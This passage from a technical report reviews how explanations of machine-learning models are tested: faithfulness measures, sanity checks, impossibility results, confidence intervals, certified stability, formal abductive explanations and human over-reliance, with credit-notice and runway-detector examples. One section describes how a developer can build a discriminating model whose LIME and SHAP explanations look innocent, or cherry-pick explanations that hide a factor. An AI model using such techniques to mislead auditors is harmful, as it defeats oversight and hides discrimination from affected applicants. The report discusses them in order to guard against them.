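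In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. They chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and the least popular method in 7%. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition, which is a test of plausibility. Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

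Some of this disagreement is harmless. The two attributions for the third lender's refusal score, (0, 0, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.2), were both correct, because the first gave the effect of removing each input on its own and the second divided the whole score among the inputs. Two attributions can therefore differ without either being false, but a reader who takes both to mean the same thing will be wrong about at least one.

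### Disagreement among the measures

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed statistics that psychologists use to check whether their tests are reliable. They trained a network to classify small photographs and used four methods to make saliency maps for 10,000 of them. They also made maps with an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using the network. A good measure of faithfulness should not favour these maps, even though they can look convincing.

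The ranking of the explanation methods depended on which pixels the researchers deleted first. When they deleted the most important pixels first, the edge detector did poorly. When they deleted the *least* important pixels first, a test in which a good map should keep the network's confidence high for longer, the ranking reversed and the edge detector came top. This is probably because outline maps give low scores to large areas of a single colour, and filling in those areas removes little information. The results also depended on the fill colour. With the most important pixels deleted first, one method won when the researchers filled the gaps with the average colour, and another won when they used random colours.

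The rankings also varied from image to image. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking for every image and 0 means random rankings, the best result was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The method that scores best on average may therefore be a bad choice for the one image that an accident investigator has to explain. Tomsett and colleagues studied a single network and present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong, not as a general finding about these measures.

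*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree. This is better than reporting only the most favourable score, but it doesn't tell an assessor which score to trust. The same problem arises with explanations that language models write of their own reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, reports that optimising this written reasoning for one measure of faithfulness does not consistently improve its results on others.

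### Scrambling the model

Researchers can test an explanation method without any of these measures by destroying what the model has learned and checking whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input. If a method still produces the same saliency map for an image of a bird once all the weights are random, the map cannot reflect what the original network had learned.

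Plain gradient maps changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, hardly changed. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the pictures. With two other methods, people could still make out the bird after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers, so somebody comparing the maps by eye could easily have missed that their signed values no longer correlated with the originals.

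Later work showed that this test is a poor way to rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that maps of pure noise get excellent scores, because two noise maps never resemble each other. They also found that guided backpropagation, which fails the test, clearly outperformed several gradient methods when the researchers covered parts of the image and observed the output.

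Part of the explanation is that scrambling only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, it cannot affect the output before or after the scrambling, so a faithful map should leave it blank both times. The task also matters. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed a modified test that used pictures of several objects, only one of which determined the label.

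A certifier can still use scrambling as a warning. If a map stays the same when every layer is randomized, the applicant should have to explain why. But a map that changes is not necessarily a good explanation, because noise would also pass this test.

### Planting a known reason

Scrambling tests explanation methods. To test a *measure*, researchers need to check whether it gives a good score to an explanation they already know is right.

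Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested four measures, including infidelity and faithfulness correlation, on explanations known to be correct. To get these explanations, they trained decision trees on 50,000 artificial images of circles, squares and crosses, and used another 2,000 for the test. For each image, they followed the tree's path from root to leaf and marked the pixels it had checked. Even the best measure was 30% away from the score a perfect explanation should receive, and the researchers concluded that current measures are not reliable enough for real use.

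This is a serious result, but the path through a tree is not the only correct explanation of its output. Suppose the third lender's score came from a tree that checks the first agency's report, and checks the second agency's only if the first is clean. For the applicant with both reports, the tree never reaches the second, so an explanation based on the path would name the first. But removing the first report would leave her score at 0.9, because the tree would then use the second. A measure based on removal would give this explanation a low score, which would correctly reflect the effect of removal. Some of the 30% may have arisen in the same way.

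Developers can also test a measure by planting a cue in the training data. For the runway detector, they could train a copy on images in which a small marker appears beside every runway, then delete the marker to confirm that the copy relies on it. A trustworthy measure should score a map that highlights the marker above one that highlights the runway. This test is close to the certifier's real problem, but it covers only the kinds of cue that developers think to plant. A measure that works for a compact marker might still fail for a cue spread along the edges of the image, like the blue padding around the aeroplane pictures.

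A less demanding test is whether a measure rates faithful explanations higher than random ones. Shanklin and colleagues mention a 2022 comparison by Chan and others that scored measures by how often they did so. Failing this test would count strongly against a measure, but the result depends on which explanations are considered faithful. For example, for single removals from the refusal score, the Shapley values had a faithfulness correlation of −1, whereas random numbers would average 0.

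*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) includes a random control of this kind. On California house prices, SHAP and LIME rankings averaged 0.63 and 0.71 on one faithfulness test, against roughly 0 for random attributions, and violated the test's rule in only 6% of cases. On wine quality, where 11 chemical features are correlated, they violated it in 20% to 26% of cases. The same explanations did much worse on a test of whether attributions respond proportionally, with violations in 33% to 51% of cases for houses and about 70% for wine. Scoring above random attributions shows that an explanation contains some information about the model, but a lender that wanted to print the attributions as points would also need the proportions to be right.

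### What an attribution cannot reveal

Even with better measures, some questions about a model cannot be answered from its attributions. Suppose a refusal score depends only on income. An applicant who earns 30,000 euros scores 0.8, and the reference applicant, who earns 50,000, scores 0.2. If the attributions have to add up to the difference between the two scores, income must get 0.6.

This is true however the score changes between the two incomes. In one model, it might fall steadily from 0.8 to 0.2. In another, it might rise to 0.9 at 34,000 before falling to 0.2. The 0.6 is the same in both models, so the applicant can't tell from it whether raising her income to 32,000 would improve her score to 0.74, as in the first model, or worsen it to 0.85, as in the second.

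Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this. The theorem has four conditions:

- The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference data.
- If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
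- The feature can vary continuously around the case in question, and the reference data include values further away.
- The type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with different behaviour elsewhere.

SHAP meets the first two conditions, as does integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the reference to the input. Ordinary neural networks meet the last condition, but linear models do not.

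Under these conditions, a person who sees only the attribution cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing when judging whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases, or whether it changes at all. If a rule for reading attributions is guaranteed to recognise a model whose output rises 80% of the time, it can be guaranteed to recognise one whose output falls at most 20% of the time, and tossing a weighted coin would do equally well.

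The theorem is about what can be guaranteed in the worst case, so real networks could be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the neighbourhood of the input, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

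Gradients reliably show the effect of a sufficiently small change, and all of these methods are correct for linear models. An assessor can also skip the attribution and run the model repeatedly. In one example, the model's output changes no faster than its inputs, and the assessor wants to know whether changing ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs would detect such an effect over 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this would work for a suspicious patch of ten pixels but not for a whole photograph.

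Despite the theorem, SHAP's numbers still divide up the score as intended, but an applicant can't use them to tell whether a small pay rise would help.

Retraining a model can also change how an explanation ranks its features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across retrained models and put every feature in order. In the paper's example, a lender retrains its model 20 times, changing only the random seed. Income ranks first about half the time and the ratio of debt to income ranks first the rest, so the reason given to an applicant could depend on chance.

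As a remedy, they recommend averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 models and reporting ties. This suits a researcher who wants to know what the data can support, but it is less suitable for a credit notice, which has to describe the one model that refused the applicant. Each notice in the example could be accurate about its own model, even though a different seed would have produced a different notice.

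### When the provider chooses the explanation

Disagreement matters more when the party choosing the explanation has a stake in what it shows. For example, a lender whose model relies on the applicant's district would prefer an explanation that mentions income instead.

Krishna and colleagues cite 2020 research by Slack and others on how vulnerable LIME and SHAP are to deliberate manipulation. A developer can build a model that discriminates but whose LIME and SHAP explanations look innocent. The explanation software works correctly, so an auditor who checked only that software would find nothing wrong.

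A provider can also mislead people without manipulating anything, by choosing among defensible explanations. Shanklin and colleagues, citing a 2022 paper by Bordt and others, note that ambiguity lets providers select explanations that are hard to contest. Suppose a lender tries 20 combinations of method, reference applicant and settings, and each has a 10% chance of leaving the district out of the top four reasons. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one left it out would be 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). Real combinations resemble each other, which lowers the figure, but the lender can also try more than 20.

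Agreement between explanation methods is not a complete safeguard either, because a developer can train a model to increase it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to do this, intended to spare users confusion, which lets the developer control how much the methods disagree. If an authority saw LIME and SHAP agree on a model trained this way, it could no longer treat them as two independent pieces of evidence.

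Authorities can limit selective reporting by having the applicant commit to an explanation method, its settings and a quality measure before anyone sees the explanations. An applicant that can choose the measure afterwards can pick one that favours its explanation. The authority then needs a basis for deciding which measure the applicant should commit to.

### Choosing a measure by what the explanation claims

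Shanklin and colleagues offer such a basis. They describe a measure of faithfulness as a combination of three choices:

faithfulness of e = A[ ℓ(ω) ], with ω drawn from ν

Here, e is the explanation and ν is the set of comparisons, meaning the altered inputs and how much weight each receives. The assessment, ℓ, is a rule for what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour. The aggregation, A, combines the assessments into one number. Nobody may pick the comparisons by looking at how the model scores them. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight existing measures in this form and showed that each version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Five of them show the pattern:

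| Measure | Comparisons | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Inputs altered at random | A small squared error in the predicted change | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Larger attributions going with larger falls | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The rationale removed | A large fall in the score | None needed |
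| Stepwise deletion | Top-ranked features removed in growing sets | A large fall in the score | Average |
| Sufficiency | Everything except the rationale removed | A small fall in the score | None needed |

Comprehensiveness and stepwise deletion, for example, have the same assessment and differ only in their comparisons.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of the differences between these measures arise because the measures test different claims, rather than because people have rival ideas of faithfulness, as they do of fairness, or measure the same thing imperfectly. All eight measures check a claim against the model's outputs, but an explanation doesn't specify which claim to check. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, for example, test claims based on different interpretations of a rationale, so more accurate measurement will not make them agree.

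This account explains the reversals in the refusal score well, but it fits some of the results from Tomsett and colleagues less well. Their ranking changed with the colour of the filler, yet readers don't take a saliency map to be a claim about grey or multicoloured pixels. That looks more like the thermometer problem. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement values may belong to either kind of disagreement. Their account is also limited to attributions and rationales.

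Someone therefore has to state what an explanation claims before anyone can test it. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about how models work should be open to disproof. Shanklin and colleagues would decide what an explanation claims, and therefore which measure to use, by considering its form, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves.

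### The credit notice as a test case

They try this on a procedure for credit notices. Researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, proposed the procedure, and the bank later sought a patent for it. The procedure groups related features into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history. It then takes the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant, and uses Shapley values to divide this difference among the factors. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

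Shanklin and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that rates highest on a particular measure. The comparisons replace the applicant's values for groups of factors with the reference applicant's values, giving most weight to very small and very large groups. For each group, the assessment records the fall in the applicant's score and the fraction of the notice's factors that were in the group. The aggregation is the correlation between these two quantities. Describing the procedure this way makes its choices explicit, so people can defend or dispute them.

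Regulation B requires the notice to be accurate about the model but does not require it to state how much each factor contributed. A 2023 policy analysis by FinRegLab, a US research organisation, supports this reading of the accuracy requirement. One purpose of the duty to give reasons is to deter discrimination, and a notice that gave an innocent but false reason would defeat that purpose.

Shanklin and colleagues give good reasons for choosing a reference applicant who only just qualified. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and it should show her where she fell short. One of the two example methods in Regulation B's official commentary makes nearly this comparison, but the other does not, so a lender could lawfully choose a different reference. The bank's researchers allowed for several references, but their illustration used a strong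 applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

There is still no settled way to treat factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in the score if corrected alone |
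|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Under the bank's procedure, a notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and recent applications. If the record of how much credit the applicant uses were wrong, correcting it would help her more than correcting either listed factor, but she would have no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail for the third lender, where correcting only one agency's report has no effect.

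Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law and its purposes don't decide between these rules, and that a lender who uses Shapley values has to justify dividing joint effects this way. The lender in this example could avoid the problem by listing all four factors, since the commentary discourages only longer lists, but a lender with 40 factors could not. Shanklin and colleagues leave justifying the assessment and the aggregation to future work.

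FinRegLab also tested tools that produce reasons for credit notices in a 2023 study with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess. Shanklin and colleagues note that this study used different criteria to assess the reasons. A lender comparing such tools should therefore check what each criterion measures, because a tool that is excellent at finding the largest contributions to a score may be poor at finding the entry that an applicant most needs to correct.

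## How much confidence can one explanation carry?

A lender that has chosen an explanation method and a measure of faithfulness still has to decide how far to trust the list of reasons it sends to one applicant. Rerunning the program or slightly changing one figure on the application might change the list. Researchers can now attach error margins to an explanation and can sometimes prove that it has certain properties, but these proofs often establish less than they seem to.

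### Confidence in the output is a separate matter

EASA asks for systems to report how confident the model is in its output, but this does not measure confidence in the explanation. The first lender's scorecard gives the exact reasons for every refusal, even if it predicts repayment poorly. The network that recognised aeroplanes by their blue padding was usually right, but an explanation that attributed its answers to the wings would have been false.

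*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves that two models can agree on every figure calculated from their test results and still rely on different things. Suppose the third lender refuses anyone whose refusal score is 0.5 or more, and its model adds 0.5 to the score of any application from a branch that has not opened yet. No test application comes from that branch, so the model has the same accuracy and confidence levels as one without the extra term. When the branch opens, the lender will refuse everyone who applies there, including people with clean records, who will score 0.6.

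This is an existence proof, and Shakhovska and colleagues don't claim that real models usually contain such a term. They conclude that a certifier has to examine the model's structure, for instance its weights or gradients. That goes a little too far, because the proof covers only results on data like the test data. An assessor who typed the new branch into an application and ran the model would find the fault without seeing the weights, but only if they thought to try it.

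### Why the reasons change between runs

For models with many features, SHAP usually estimates its values from a random sample. In a random order of the refusal score's three features, the first agency's report is equally likely to add 0.6 or nothing. Its average over N random orders therefore has a standard error of 0.3/√N, which is about 0.09 for ten orders and 0.03 for 100. High debts add 0.2 in every order, so their estimate has no sampling error.

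The true Shapley values are 0.3 for each agency's report and 0.2 for the debts. With ten orders, there is a 34% chance that one of the reports will get a lower estimate than the debts, and a notice with room for two reasons would then list the wrong pair. With 100 orders, the chance is about 0.1%. LIME's results vary too, because a different random set of altered inputs gives its simple model different weights.

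Lee and colleagues want claims about how models work to be reproducible, and a list of reasons that depends on the random seed is not. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, make the problem visible by giving each attribution an interval. They treat the explanation as a statistical estimate:

f(z) = φ·z + error

Here z is an altered copy of the input, f(z) is the model's output for it and φ is the list of attributions. The error may be larger for copies further from the original. From the sampled copies, the method calculates a 95% credible interval for each attribution, a range that contains it with 95% probability if the assumptions hold. For one defendant in the COMPAS data, the intervals from 100 copies overlapped too much to show which feature mattered most. With 2,000 copies, the defendant's sex clearly ranked first.

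Slack and colleagues checked the intervals from 100 copies against the attributions from 10,000. Across two tabular datasets and several kinds of image, the LIME intervals contained the 10,000-copy value 91.4% to 97.2% of the time, and the SHAP intervals 87.9% to 98.4%. The lowest figure was for COMPAS, where the SHAP intervals were somewhat too narrow.

The "true" value in this check is the same method's answer with more samples, so the interval covers only sampling error. Take the model whose risk score is (T − 37)², and a patient whose temperature T is 37 °C. If LIME samples temperatures evenly between 35 and 39 °C, the best straight line through the scores is flat. With 10,000 samples, the interval for the slope would extend only a few hundredths of a point per degree either side of zero. The explanation "temperature does not affect this patient's risk" would look very certain, although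 a rise or fall of two degrees adds 4 points to the score.

Slack and colleagues also estimate how badly the simple model fits. They prove that this misfit does not disappear as the number of samples increases, while the intervals for the attributions shrink to zero, so a certifier who receives the intervals should ask for the misfit too. Neither the intervals nor the misfit estimate protects against a dishonest developer, since the researchers expect their versions of LIME and SHAP to be open to the same manipulation as the originals.

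Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many samples, and the number needed also differs widely between cases. For pictures of the handwritten digit 4, it ranged from 200 to 20,000 at the stricter levels of certainty. A lender that used the same number for everyone would therefore give some applicants reliable reasons and others nearly random ones.

A notice depends more on the order of the reasons than on their exact size. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether the top features would keep their places under unlimited sampling. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, allowing a 5% chance of error, they could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the cases they tried. They propose sampling until the ranking is clear. Repeating an ordinary statistical test until it passes would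 confirm wrong rankings too often, so their algorithms either use a test designed for repeated checks or discard the inconclusive samples.

The variation between runs is also the baseline for judging any other change. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested how grouping numerical values into ranges affects explanations. With five or more ranges, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did between two runs on identical data. With three equally wide ranges, SHAP's attributions typically shifted by about 5% of the total, enough to reorder the features in the middle of the ranking but not those at the top. Some explanations changed substantially while the prediction stayed the same, so an operator watching only the output would not have noticed.

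### How much an explanation changes when the input does

Yeh and colleagues, who proposed infidelity, also defined a measure of stability called maximum sensitivity. It is the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by no more than a chosen distance r:

SENS(φ, x, r) = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

The double bars stand for distance, and a lower value means a steadier explanation. Suppose the explanation of the temperature score is the slope of its curve, 2(T − 37). The slope is 4 at 39 °C and 4.2 at 39.1 °C, so for r = 0.1 the maximum sensitivity is 0.2. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation always gets the best possible score, even if it is nonsense, and that an explanation of a sensitive model should also be sensitive.

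They therefore recommend lowering sensitivity only if infidelity does not rise. One way to do this is to average the explanations of many slightly altered copies of the input. On pictures of handwritten digits, averaging cut the sensitivity of gradient maps from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On small colour photographs, sensitivity stayed at 1.15 and infidelity fell slightly. But an averaged explanation describes nearby cases as well as the case itself, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* identifies this as the real tension between stability and faithfulness. This may be acceptable for a heat map of a runway, but it is harder to defend in a credit notice, which is supposed to describe one applicant.

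The stability of an explanation also depends as much on the explanation method as on the model. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) compared three networks that read chest X-rays, all with an AUC above 0.99. InceptionV3 had the most stable heat maps under one method, and DenseNet201 had the most stable under a closely related method. Elangovan and Ting urge companies to name the method in regulatory submissions.

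### Certified stability

Developers usually estimate maximum sensitivity by testing random inputs close to the original, so they can easily miss the worst one. Researchers have shown that changes too small to see can completely change a heat map without affecting the model's answer. A stability certificate rules this out for every change up to a stated size.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify heat maps one pixel at a time. They add random noise to an image 100 times, make a heat map for each noisy copy, and mark the pixels in the top part of the ranking, say the top 30%. If statistical tests show that a pixel would be marked in more than 75% of noisy copies, they certify it as important. If it would be left unmarked in more than 75%, they certify it as unimportant. Otherwise they give no verdict. A theorem then guarantees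 that the verdicts stay the same for any change to the image smaller than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence, and it applies to the combined map, not to the heat map of the original image.

A radius of 0.10 is very small. Each image contains 150,528 colour values. If these run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, as is usual, the certificate covers changing about 650 of them by one step each. Ordinary camera noise would usually change far more. So the certificate offers some protection against a carefully designed attack, but it gives a pilot little evidence about whether the map would stay much the same with a different sensor or a bit of haze.

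Anani and colleagues also show that stability alone is weak evidence that an explanation is good. They tested 12 explanation methods on five networks, partly with grids of four pictures in which a good map should highlight the picture that matches the answer. Two gradient methods, applied to the last layers of a network, produced nearly constant, grid-like maps. These maps had very high certification rates but picked out the right picture no better than chance. Deleting the pixels they highlighted still made the network's confidence fall steeply, probably because a grid of holes disrupts any picture. An applicant who reported only stability and a deletion score could therefore have made these maps look excellent.

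A rationale needs a different kind of stability, in that the answer should not change when more features are added to it. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a network recognised a sea turtle from the parts of a photograph that LIME had selected, but changed its answer to "coral reef" when three more patches were restored. The paper calls a rationale hard-stable if adding any set of up to r features leaves the answer unchanged, and measures soft stability as the share of such additions that leave it unchanged.

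Earlier certificates for hard stability required developers to replace the model with a smoothed version that was often much less accurate. Jin and colleagues instead test the original model on random additions to the rationale. If 299 of them all leave the answer unchanged, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of possible additions would change it. Their images have 196 patches, of which the rationale keeps 49, so there are about 530,000 ways to add up to three of the rest. Even if all 299 samples pass, more than 5,000 of these additions could still change the answer. The test is therefore good evidence that a random addition will not change the answer, but weak evidence that someone searching for one that does would fail.

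*Certified Circuits* (2026) gives stability guarantees for circuits, the parts of a network that researchers identify as doing a particular job. It warns that people could mistake a certified explanation for a complete account of the model.

### Proving that the named features are enough

A stability certificate starts with an explanation that another method produced. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) contrasts this with deriving the explanation by formal verification, so that its claims are already proved.

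The best-known explanations of this kind are *abductive explanations*, developed by Alexey Ignatiev, Joao Marques-Silva and others. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) defines an abductive explanation as a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the model's decision, whatever values the other features take within their ranges. "Minimal" means that removing any feature from the set would break the guarantee.

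For the third lender's applicant with all three marks against her, {x₁} is an abductive explanation. The first agency's report alone gives a score of at least 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, above the threshold of 0.5, whatever the values of the other two features. {x₂} is another, for the same reason. {x₃} is not, because high debts with no missed payment give only 0.3. The set {x₁, x₂} also guarantees the refusal, but it isn't minimal.

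To find such a set, a program starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one at a time. At each step, a verifier checks whether any values of the free features would change the decision. If the program frees x₁ first, the second report still guarantees refusal, so x₁ stays free. Freeing x₂ as well would allow a score of 0.3, so x₂ stays fixed. The program can then free x₃, which leaves {x₂}. If it had started with x₂, it would have found {x₁}. The program cannot test the two reports separately and then free both, because each can be freed only while the other is fixed.

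A notice that gave only {x₁} could mislead the applicant in the same way as the Shapley values, since correcting that report alone would not help her. Listing every abductive explanation would solve this, because she can change the decision only by changing at least one feature in each. But a model with 40 features may have too many explanations to list.

### What proofs can handle today

Verification queries become very hard to solve for large networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reduces the work by starting with a much smaller version of the network and restoring detail only where the proof requires it. Developers can also stop early with a set that is sufficient but not yet minimal.

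Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, take another route, in work supported by the DEEL programme and partly carried out at Airbus. Their method calculates rough limits on how far each pixel could push the network towards another answer, adds up these worst cases and frees a whole batch of pixels if the total is too small to matter. When the method frees a pixel, the proof is sound, but the limits are sometimes too rough to free pixels that are in fact unnecessary. They compared it with VERIX+, an earlier method that uses an exact verifier, on a computer with a laptop-class processor:

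| Network | Accuracy | VERIX+ | FAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 93.8% | 280 features, 14 s | 225 features, 9 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 96.3% | 160 features, 57 s | 122 features, 6 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 85.9% | 313 features, 56 s | 333 features, 5 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 90.3% | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 7 s |

The figures are averages per explanation. These networks are tiny by current standards, and two have only two hidden layers of ten units each. Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a network with five convolutional layers that classifies colour photographs of 1,024 pixels. The exact method ran out of time or memory. FAME took about 32 minutes per picture on a powerful graphics processor, and its explanations still included more than half the pixels. The landing system's images have 256 times as many pixels, and a pilot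 could not use a list of half of them.

For images, the method is also limited because its proofs let each free pixel vary only slightly, by 5% of its range for the digits and 1% for the traffic signs. Suppose a classifier relies on a source tag in the corner of a horse picture. The tag would still be legible if its pixels changed by 1%, so the proof might free all of them and produce an explanation that omits the tag. The certifier would then miss the cue they were looking for, even though the proof was correct. If no small change anywhere can alter the answer, the explanation is empty, so the method may produce smaller explanations for more robust networks.

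Letting the pixels take any value would avoid this problem, but enough free pixels could form a different object, so the explanation would probably have to include most of the picture. The full definition works much better for tables with few features. But it also counts combinations that never occur, such as an 18-year-old with 30 years in the same job, so the explanation may include more features than any real case requires.

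Probabilistic versions relax the guarantee by requiring the decision to stay the same for most values of the other features instead of all of them. Jin and colleagues mention several, including Anchors, a 2018 method from the developers of LIME. The result depends on how likely each combination of values is. If every combination in the refusal score is equally likely, fixing x₃ preserves the refusal in 75% of cases. The figure is the same when no feature is fixed, because the lender refuses three-quarters of all combinations. If the two agencies always agree and only one applicant in ten has missed a payment, the figure falls to 10%. Anyone seeking certification with such a method would have to justify both the required percentage and the assumed population.

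### From one explanation to thousands

A lender sends out thousands of notices, and a regulator may care more about how many are wrong than about any one of them. Suppose assessors check n cases and find no failed explanation. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, they need enough cases to make this chance at most 5% when p is 1%:

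0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

They therefore need 299 cases, the same number as for a warning that 99% of pilots must understand. For a rate of 0.1%, they would need 2,995. If one explanation fails, the lender cannot replace that case and continue. It could plan from the start to allow one failure, but would then need 473 cases to support the claim for a 1% rate.

Jin and colleagues' theorem uses the same formula, but their 299 tests are variations on a single explanation, so a regulator would learn nothing from them about the next applicant.

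The calculation also assumes that assessors draw the cases at random from the decisions the system will make in operation. At ten images a second, a landing system produces 299 images in half a minute, but they all show the same runway in the same light, so they are far from independent. If the authority wants the 1% limit to hold separately in clear weather, haze, rain, snow and darkness, it needs 299 cases of each, or 1,495 in total.

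The other assumption is that the pass criterion is valid. If the faithfulness test detects only half of all false explanations, 299 passes show that the rate of detectable false explanations is below 1%, so the true rate could be almost 2%. If it detects one in ten, the true rate could be almost 10%. If the test had been to ask loan officers whether the reasons sounded right, the second lender's income rule would have passed every time, however many cases were tested.

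Even if a valid result shows that fewer than 1% of explanations are false, a lender that refuses 100,000 people a year could still send nearly 1,000 of them false reasons.

### Which claims the guarantees could support

In a certification file, each guarantee belongs beside a specific claim:

| Guarantee | Claim it could support | What the applicant must also show |
|---|---|---|
| Interval or confirmed ranking | Running the method again would give the same reasons | The method suits the model |
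| Stability certificate | No input change up to a stated size would alter the explanation | Changes in service are that small |
| Abductive explanation over full ranges | The named features settle this decision | The ranges cover every permitted input |
| Abductive explanation for small changes | Small changes to the other features cannot alter this decision | The size of change is relevant to safety |
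| Clean sample of cases | Explanations fail the chosen test less often than a stated rate | The cases match operation and the test is valid |

An applicant for certification can combine the ranking test with random sampling. A lender might count a notice as passing if Goldwasser and Hooker's ranking test confirms its main reason, then check 299 random refusals. If the test could not confirm the main reason for a quarter of loan applicants, as on the German data, the lender would have a 68% chance of failing within the first four cases. It could fix this before the assessment by drawing more samples for the loan applicants whose rankings are unclear.

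## Do explanations help people catch a model's errors?

A faithful explanation may still not help the person who reads it. Under the EU's AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to override it, and the US exemption for medical software relies on doctors to reject bad recommendations. Both rules assume that people who see a model's reasons can tell when it is wrong. Researchers test this by giving people a mix of right and wrong advice and counting how often they follow each.

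### Measuring reliance

*Over-reliance* is the share of a model's wrong answers that people accept, and *under-reliance* is the share of its right answers that they reject. Suppose people make 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice from a model that is right 80 times:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
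| Under-reliance | 10% | 2.5% |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy of people and model together | 80% | 82% |

Explanations can raise a team's accuracy by two points while reducing the number of model errors that people catch from eight to four. This can happen when explanations make all of the model's advice more persuasive and most of that advice is right. A certifier worried about rare, dangerous errors therefore needs a measure of over-reliance separate from team accuracy.

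Researchers also compare the team with the people alone and the model alone. Without explanations, the team in this example is only as accurate as the model, so the people add no accuracy overall. Measuring over-reliance also requires a comparison with people's unaided answers, because people may agree with a wrong answer that they would have given anyway. A study that shows people only correct advice cannot measure over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has this limitation.

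Another measure is *simulatability*, or how well people can predict the model's output for a new input. It tests whether people understand the model, not whether they can tell when it is wrong. A doctor may know that a model predicts pneumonia for everyone over 80 and still be unsure whether a particular 85-year-old has it. In the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see inside a simple model were better at predicting its outputs but worse at correcting its large mistakes. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, warn that tests of this kind can mislead people about how well they and a model will perform together.

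Ratings of satisfaction or trust are even less informative. When Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with a model's help, 63% of those who received one type of explanation found the help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the model's answer and confidence, but the two groups were about equally accurate. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) tested heat maps on 21 expert and student controllers. The heat maps reduced the controllers' mental workload, measured from their brain activity, and made them more willing to use the system. Those are benefits, but a controller who finds a system easy to use may also be more likely to accept its mistakes.

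### Clinicians with a biased model

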